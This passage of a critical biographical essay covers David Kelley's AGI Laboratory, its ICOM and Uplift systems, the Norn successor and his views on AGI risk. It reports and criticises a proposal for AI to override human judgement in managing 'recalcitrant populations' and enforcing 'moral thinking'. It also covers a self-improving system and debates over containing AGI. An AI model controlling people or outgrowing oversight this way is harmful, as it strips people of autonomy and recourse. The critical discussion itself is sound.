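The first step is doubtful, though. Even if only minds can value things, it doesn't follow that only minds are valuable, or that they are the most valuable things. A person can value a forest or a dog for its own sake. Kelley also counts potential for humans but only present ability for everything else. This rule protects a newborn baby, who would otherwise rank below many animals. It protects a person with permanent brain damage much less, and it doesn't count a seed AI's potential, even though a seed AI's abilities are all still potential.

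The more serious problem is with beings that fall below the threshold but can suffer. A mouse can't generate much knowledge, but it can certainly feel pain. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* quotes the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who holds that we have a duty not to cause "gratuitous suffering to sentient beings", whether on purpose or through recklessness. Birch bases this duty on the capacity to suffer and requires no minimum intelligence. Kelley can reply that SSIVA gives lesser beings some value, since he speaks of degrees. But that would still allow the interests of beings above the threshold to come first in every conflict.

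Birch's approach also has drawbacks. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* argues that certain ethical principles, together with recent science and engineering, could make human interests a very low priority. It leaves open whether to accept that result or reject the principles. SSIVA avoids this problem for insects but only partly for machines, because each program above the threshold would count as much as a person, and there could be a large number of them.

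### Managing "recalcitrant populations"

In 2018 Kelley and Waser wrote about using ICOM to control people. Their paper, *Feasibility Study and Practical Applications Using Independent Core Observer Model AGI Systems* (2019), is about changing the behaviour of "recalcitrant populations". They argued that ICOM systems are well suited to managing people's "soft behaviors and judgements, in place of human judgement", to ensure compliance, and that the systems might enforce safer standards and "moral thinking". Kelley announced the paper on the Lifeboat Foundation's site (2018) and thanked a Dr Jordan, from a medical facility in Salt Lake, for help with its medical side.

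The best argument for the idea is that humans already do this work, often badly. Guards and clinicians get tired, hold grudges and treat similar people differently. A machine that applied one standard to everyone might be fairer, and its records would be easier to audit.

But consistency only helps if the standard is a good one, and "recalcitrant" just means refusing to do as one is told. That describes prisoners, patients who decline treatment and political dissidents. Enforcing moral thinking goes further than enforcing behaviour, because it leaves a person no room to comply while privately disagreeing. Replacing human judgement also removes the official whom a mistreated person could confront or sue. The machine would also have assumptions about emotion built into it, including the Western model that its designers had forced on it.

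Kelley's own ethical theory, SSIVA, makes the proposal harder to defend. It puts independent intelligence first and gives full moral standing to a stubborn adult, who is well above its threshold. Anyone who accepts the theory ought to be suspicious of a machine for overriding independent intelligence.

The paper describes a "theoretical usage" of ICOM, so it can support the claim that someone could build such a system, but only a trial could show that the system changes behaviour. At the time, the evidence for ICOM's own emotional life came mostly from tests of an isolated core, which are very weak grounds for putting it in charge of anyone.

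### Where the papers appeared and who read them

The BICA Society's conferences published the 2016 motivation paper, the isolation results and the behaviour paper, all peer-reviewed, in proceedings from the academic publishers Elsevier and Springer. Kelley was also rebuilding the society's website as a volunteer. Such overlap is normal in a small field, but it means the laboratory's main scientific outlet was a community he helped to run.

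Other work appeared at the spring symposia of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) at Stanford, where researchers often present early-stage ideas. Three chapters appeared in Newton Lee's *Google It* (Springer, 2016). The references for one chapter include four Wikipedia articles and *Transcendence*, which peer reviewers for a technical journal would probably have questioned.

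Kelley's list of "Published Scientific Papers" has 19 entries, but one appears twice and Waser alone wrote another. The list also includes a diagram, an article on Kelley's own website and a paper dated October 2018 that is still marked as pending at the journal *Informatica*.

Few outsiders seem to have taken up the work. The academic index AMiner lists no citations for the behaviour paper, though such indexes often miss some citations. Nobody outside the group is known to have rebuilt the emotional core and repeated the isolation studies.

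## Uplift, Kyrtin Atreides and the laboratory, 2019 to 2026

ICOM's emotional core could choose between thoughts, but the design had no convincing way to produce them. From 2019 the laboratory had people help supply the thoughts. It called an ICOM system with this kind of human help a mediated artificial superintelligence (mASI), and named the one it ran Uplift. AGI Laboratory dates the project from mid-2019 to January 2022.

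Much of what is known about Uplift comes from Kyrtin Atreides, the laboratory's chief operations officer. In The Entropy Podcast's *Reimagining Intelligence The Future of AGI with Kyrtin Atreides*, he calls Kelley "my co-founder". The episode is undated but was probably recorded in late 2025, since Atreides mentions the kind of AI people have grown familiar with "in the past three years" and ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

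The host says Atreides had guided the company's work for more than six years, which puts his arrival in about 2019, three years after the company began. Kelley called himself its founder on his page from about 2020. Atreides may be thinking of Norn, Uplift's planned successor, which the two men present as their joint invention.

### How Uplift worked

Uplift started from a seed of mostly text that supplied its first knowledge. It stored knowledge as a graph of ideas and the connections between them, which grew as Uplift ran. When a message came in, people called mediators could add context and rate how they felt about it. The core then compared those ratings with its own emotional state, as in any ICOM system, and the result determined whether Uplift acted.

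Suppose someone asks whether a town should ban cars from its centre. One mediator connects the question with shop takings and marks it as worrying, while another connects it with children's asthma and marks it as hopeful. Uplift then has two considerations, with feelings attached, that it did not have to find itself.

To reply, Uplift used a small language model, a program that predicts likely text, to turn the relevant part of the graph into prose. Atreides told The Entropy Podcast that the ICOM system was "basically beating it until it gave a satisfactory answer". Uplift kept rewording its request until the draft was close enough to the meaning in the graph. The whole process was deliberately slow.

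The seed shaped Uplift more than the laboratory had expected. It held so much of Kelley's writing that Uplift picked up his quirks, and his colleagues joked that he had accidentally made a weak clone of himself. Atreides is now trying to do the same deliberately with his own writing. He has written more than 430 numbered posts, most about a page long, that connect research findings with current events. He has compiled some of them into a seed for the next system, which he hopes will act as his digital stand-in.

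### What the tests could measure

In May 2021 a critic, Eric Holloway, called the Uplift concept a classic example of "Soylent AI", according to Mind Matters' *Can Uplift, a “Hive Mind” Chatbot, Solve Your Business Problems?* (2021). The name comes from *Soylent Green*, a film in which a popular food turns out to be made of people. Mind Matters belongs to the Discovery Institute, which argues that machines can't match human minds, so it was unlikely to judge Uplift favorably. The laboratory also never hid its mediators, since the word "mediated" is in the system's name. But the comparison points to a real difficulty in testing such a system.

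In 2019 Kelley published preliminary results comparing the mASI with individuals and groups on an intelligence test. He also included tests meant to detect early signs of consciousness. Beating individuals means little here, because a group of people can do very well without a machine. Suppose five people each have a 60% chance of solving a puzzle, work independently and always recognise the right answer once one of them finds it. All five would fail only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵), so together they would solve about 99% of the puzzles. With the same five people as mediators, the mASI could score 99% even if its core did nothing useful.

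Comparing the mASI with a separate human group is better, but the groups may differ in ability or time to think. A cleaner test would give the same mediators two rounds of equally hard questions, one with the real core and one with a dummy that pooled their suggestions in the same way but set its emotions at random. Any gap between the scores would then be the core's contribution.

Atreides tells a story that seems to show the core thinking for itself. He used his access to Uplift's internals to feed it false emotional ratings, hoping to reverse one of its conclusions. The conclusion stayed the same, and a stray thought reading "I see what you did there" appeared in the system. He found this funny and a little creepy.

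Emotions are supposed to drive decisions in ICOM, but the attempt to manipulate Uplift by changing the emotional ratings may have failed because those ratings did not matter much. The laboratory could answer that one false input was too weak to outweigh the core's existing state. Repeating the test with increasingly strong ratings would settle it, because the conclusion ought to change at some point. The stray thought is a common joke, which Uplift could have picked up from its language model or its memory full of human writing.

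He also says that nobody breached Uplift in the two and a half years it was open to the public, but that only "a few people" tried.

### From e-governance to Aruba

The laboratory hoped Uplift would be useful to governments. An IAmTranshuman post proposing "transhuman" governance argued that absolute democracy doesn't work on a large scale, because people can't vote on every decision. The laboratory then announced a study from Provo, "Building Better Policy in e-Governance", and asked for volunteers. The study, which was to include Uplift, would look for signs of how well different approaches to e-governance performed. The laboratory published the experimental framework, but no results are known.

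Uplift's last big task was also about policy. AGI Laboratory says the system wrote a 13-page report, with cited sources, advising a small country on more than half a dozen subjects. The country was almost certainly Aruba. Cyber Magazine's *Norn AI system tested by Government of Aruba* describes such a report but credits it to an early version of Norn. Despite the headline, the article says the laboratory's own team set the question, and it quotes nobody from Aruba's government.

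The team asked the system how it would diversify Aruba's economy and establish a trade hub if it governed the island. The report proposed growth in shipping, finance, medical tourism, education and high technology. It recommended a live model of the region's shipping, air traffic and financial activity, and port charges below those of Aruba's competitors. It also proposed improving morale among hotel workers and passing laws that would make Aruba the "Swiss bank of the Caribbean".

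Some of this is sensible, such as using medical tourism to pay for better health care on the island, which connects two problems. But the team had already named diversification and a trade hub in its question, so the advice on shipping mostly adds detail to that request. The proposal to become a tax haven needed much more caution, because larger countries that lose revenue to tax havens can retaliate.

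Cyber Magazine compares the report to the work of leading consulting firms, without naming anyone who judged it. Kelley's day job was at one of those firms, so he would have known what their reports look like, but he was also the system's lead developer. In a fair test, economists who know the Caribbean would have ranked Uplift's report alongside several by human consultants, without being told who wrote each one.

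According to the article, the team left the system to work "unaided", and Atreides recalls that no human had read the report before it reached him by email. If so, the mediators helped less with the report than with Uplift's ordinary replies, though they had been adding to Uplift's memory for two and a half years. Atreides nonetheless said the team had finally achieved the "magic component" of general intelligence.

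### A protocol for machines that might suffer

Kelley took seriously the possibility that his systems could feel. He told Cyber Magazine that his "Eureka moment" came when a psychologist looked at the results of an isolation study and found that the system had responded to pain just as one would expect a human to. Kelley concluded that such a study on anything more than a toy system would be close to torture.

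In 2019 Kelley and Atreides wrote the AGI Protocol, a laboratory procedure for assessing systems that might have emotional experiences and treating them ethically. It is practical because it doesn't require proof that a system is conscious, and researchers have to decide how to treat a system long before philosophers agree on what consciousness is. Its drawback is that the builders assess their own machine, and they may have reasons to announce that it has feelings or to ignore those feelings when they become inconvenient.

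Uplift was a hard case for any such procedure. The laboratory taught Uplift ethics using SSIVA, Kelley's theory of moral worth, and Atreides says Uplift met many of the middling definitions of AGI. Such a system might have had a claim to the moral standing of a person under SSIVA, but the laboratory ended the project in January 2022. Atreides now calls consciousness "the C word" and prefers not to discuss it.

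In a post on IAmTranshuman about the protocols, the laboratory complained that industries without standards end up with "pseudo-scientific metrics dominated by marketing departments". Norn's own publicity fits that description, because it promises 90% reductions in data, cost and energy use without giving a baseline.

### Kelley on losing control

On 7 February 2021, Kelley debated Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the open-source AI research group EleutherAI, at a U.S. Transhumanist Party event. They debated whether AGI is likely to be benevolent and good for people without special safeguards or restrictions on its development. Kelley followed the debate with an essay on IAmTranshuman titled "The Case for the Offspring of the Humanity", and said that the question was central to his position on existential risk.

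The title's comparison of AGI to humanity's child is more comforting than it should be, because children share their parents' biology and grow up among them, while a program inherits only what its designers manage to put in. Kelley had tried to put in human-like emotions. Even if he succeeded, those emotions would not guarantee peaceful behavior, since people who have them have started wars.

In an appeal dated 26 March 2021, Kelley wrote that artificial superintelligence was coming eventually. Even if people built only an AGI, he wrote, it would go on to create a superintelligence, "and we lose control at some point".

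The second step is open to doubt, because an AGI as capable as an ordinary engineer might not know how to build something much smarter, and the people running it could refuse it the hardware. If Atreides is right about the middling definitions, Uplift was an AGI of sorts, and it created no superintelligence. Kelley could reply that Uplift could not rewrite its own code but later systems might be able to.

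His remedy was collective superintelligence, in which groups of people and machines think together as they did in Uplift. He hoped such groups would make humanity strong enough to contain AGI. People who wanted to could then move towards becoming fully digital, and eventually they could contain superintelligence too. This plan is a special safeguard, so it is hard to reconcile with the view that AGI needs none.

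Its main problem is speed. A system that waits for people to add their context and feelings can't think faster than they do, while an unmediated rival doesn't have to wait. The laboratory knew about the delay, since one purpose of rebuilding Uplift was to make it work in real time.

### Open source, and second thoughts

Kelley wanted to give collective systems to everyone, and in the March appeal he called open-sourcing them "our only hope for keeping up". This was a change for a company that had marked its design "Patent Pending" in 2016.

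Within three weeks he was less certain, and on 15 April he published a post asking whether open source was good for AGI research or "a Suicide Pact". He wrote that the laboratory had "just assumed" openness was good. It had already published some code in papers and blog posts, and had planned to release a version of the mASI.

There was good reason to hesitate over releasing the mASI. It was meant to be a tool for containing AGI, but it ran on ICOM, which Kelley regarded as an architecture for AGI, and anyone who downloaded it could have removed the mediators. But a release would also have let outsiders repeat the laboratory's tests, which its research badly needed. They could have found out whether the core did much without its mediators, and if it did little, the danger would have been small.

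The Collective Superintelligence Summit was supposed to help decide how to handle a release. It was scheduled for 4 June 2021, with ten hours of talks, panels and workshops on Zoom and YouTube. The BICA Society, AGI Laboratory and the Foundation jointly ran it, and Kelley had a part in all three. Attendance fees were to pay for cloud computing, support and publishing. Papers had to be at least four pages long, with no upper limit, and Kelley admitted that the field had produced few papers. The call for papers described the summit as the first of an annual series, but there is no sign of a second.

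He also chaired BICA\*AI 2021, the BICA Society's conference, which was part of a September summit of the International Society for the Study of Information. A grant covered everyone's publishing costs, and Kelley offered to help people whose papers did not meet the standard. His biography on IAmTranshuman calls him "Executive Director for BICA\*AI".

### Norn

After the policy report, AGI Laboratory began rebuilding the system under the name Norn. Uplift was the seventh generation of ICOM, and Norn is to be the eighth. Atreides says the team had put off building proper infrastructure for Uplift to start research a couple of years sooner. He thinks this was the right choice because the research showed what the infrastructure had to do, but it left the team with a system they couldn't sell.

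Norn is supposed to run in real time, add computing power as needed and improve its own code. It would also include a component that one of the laboratory's members owns and spent ten years developing. The laboratory says major financial firms have already used this component.

The database has been a serious obstacle. Atreides told The Entropy Podcast that the team took a list of 20 requirements to the leading graph database suppliers, and that all of them said they couldn't or wouldn't meet it. The laboratory then applied for a patent on its own method, but the team still has to build the database.

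The laboratory is probably short of money. The *Norn.ai* entry in Bouncewatch, a start-up database, lists six employees and one investment, a $100,000 "pre-seed" round dated 1 May 2021, with no investor named. That sum would pay one experienced American software engineer for less than a year. The laboratory has since said it was entering a Series A round, usually a young company's first large investment, but nothing shows that it raised the money. According to Bouncewatch, commercial use of the eighth generation will begin "following funding". In the podcast Atreides still spoke of it as something to come, and the laboratory has not released it.

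Self-improving code makes Norn riskier than Uplift, and Atreides agrees that people should generally be afraid of it. He defines the hardest version of the problem as making a system's ethics improve at the same pace as its intelligence. He proposes starting each Norn system from the philosophy or culture of a different group of people, then making the systems accountable to one another. Each would suit the people it served, and together they would stay aligned with humanity as a whole.

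In 2021 Kelley wanted people and machines to keep AGI in check together, but here machines do most of the checking. Systems with different seeds might catch a prejudice that belongs to one culture, but not a flaw in ICOM itself, because they would all share it. Atreides also doesn't explain what happens when two cultures want incompatible things, or how the systems would stop a system that ignored the others.

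He has little respect for the rest of the industry. The podcast's notes sum up his view as "Real AGI won't be LLM-based" (an LLM is a large language model), and he argues that whenever experts look closely at such systems, the systems prove unable to do the work. But in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder (2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.

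Atreides also predicts that data centres full of graphics processors will sit idle, because Norn will work mainly in ordinary memory, which uses far less electricity. But memory only stores data, and Norn would still need a processor of some kind to do the computation. A fair comparison would measure the electricity each complete system needs for the same task.

He has proposed a good test of Norn, which is to demonstrate it in cybersecurity, because it is easier to tell whether an attacker got in than whether a machine understands. He looks forward to giving it to people who break systems professionally.

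### Recent papers and unfinished books

Kelley has continued to publish with Atreides. Their 2024 paper in *Cognitive Systems Research*, "Cognitive Biases in Natural Language", tested software that looks for 188 kinds of bias in text. The paper grew out of the same interest as the Cognitive Bias Foundation. A small group of volunteers marked the biases they found in sample passages, and their pooled answers served as the standard. The software did better than the average volunteer but worse than the best one.

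This claim is more modest than those about Uplift and easier to check, because another team could give the same passages to new readers. The weak point is that the volunteers' answers are the standard. If they all missed a bias that the software found, the scoring would count the software's answer as a mistake.

The three books that Kelley was writing in about 2020 do not seem to have come out.
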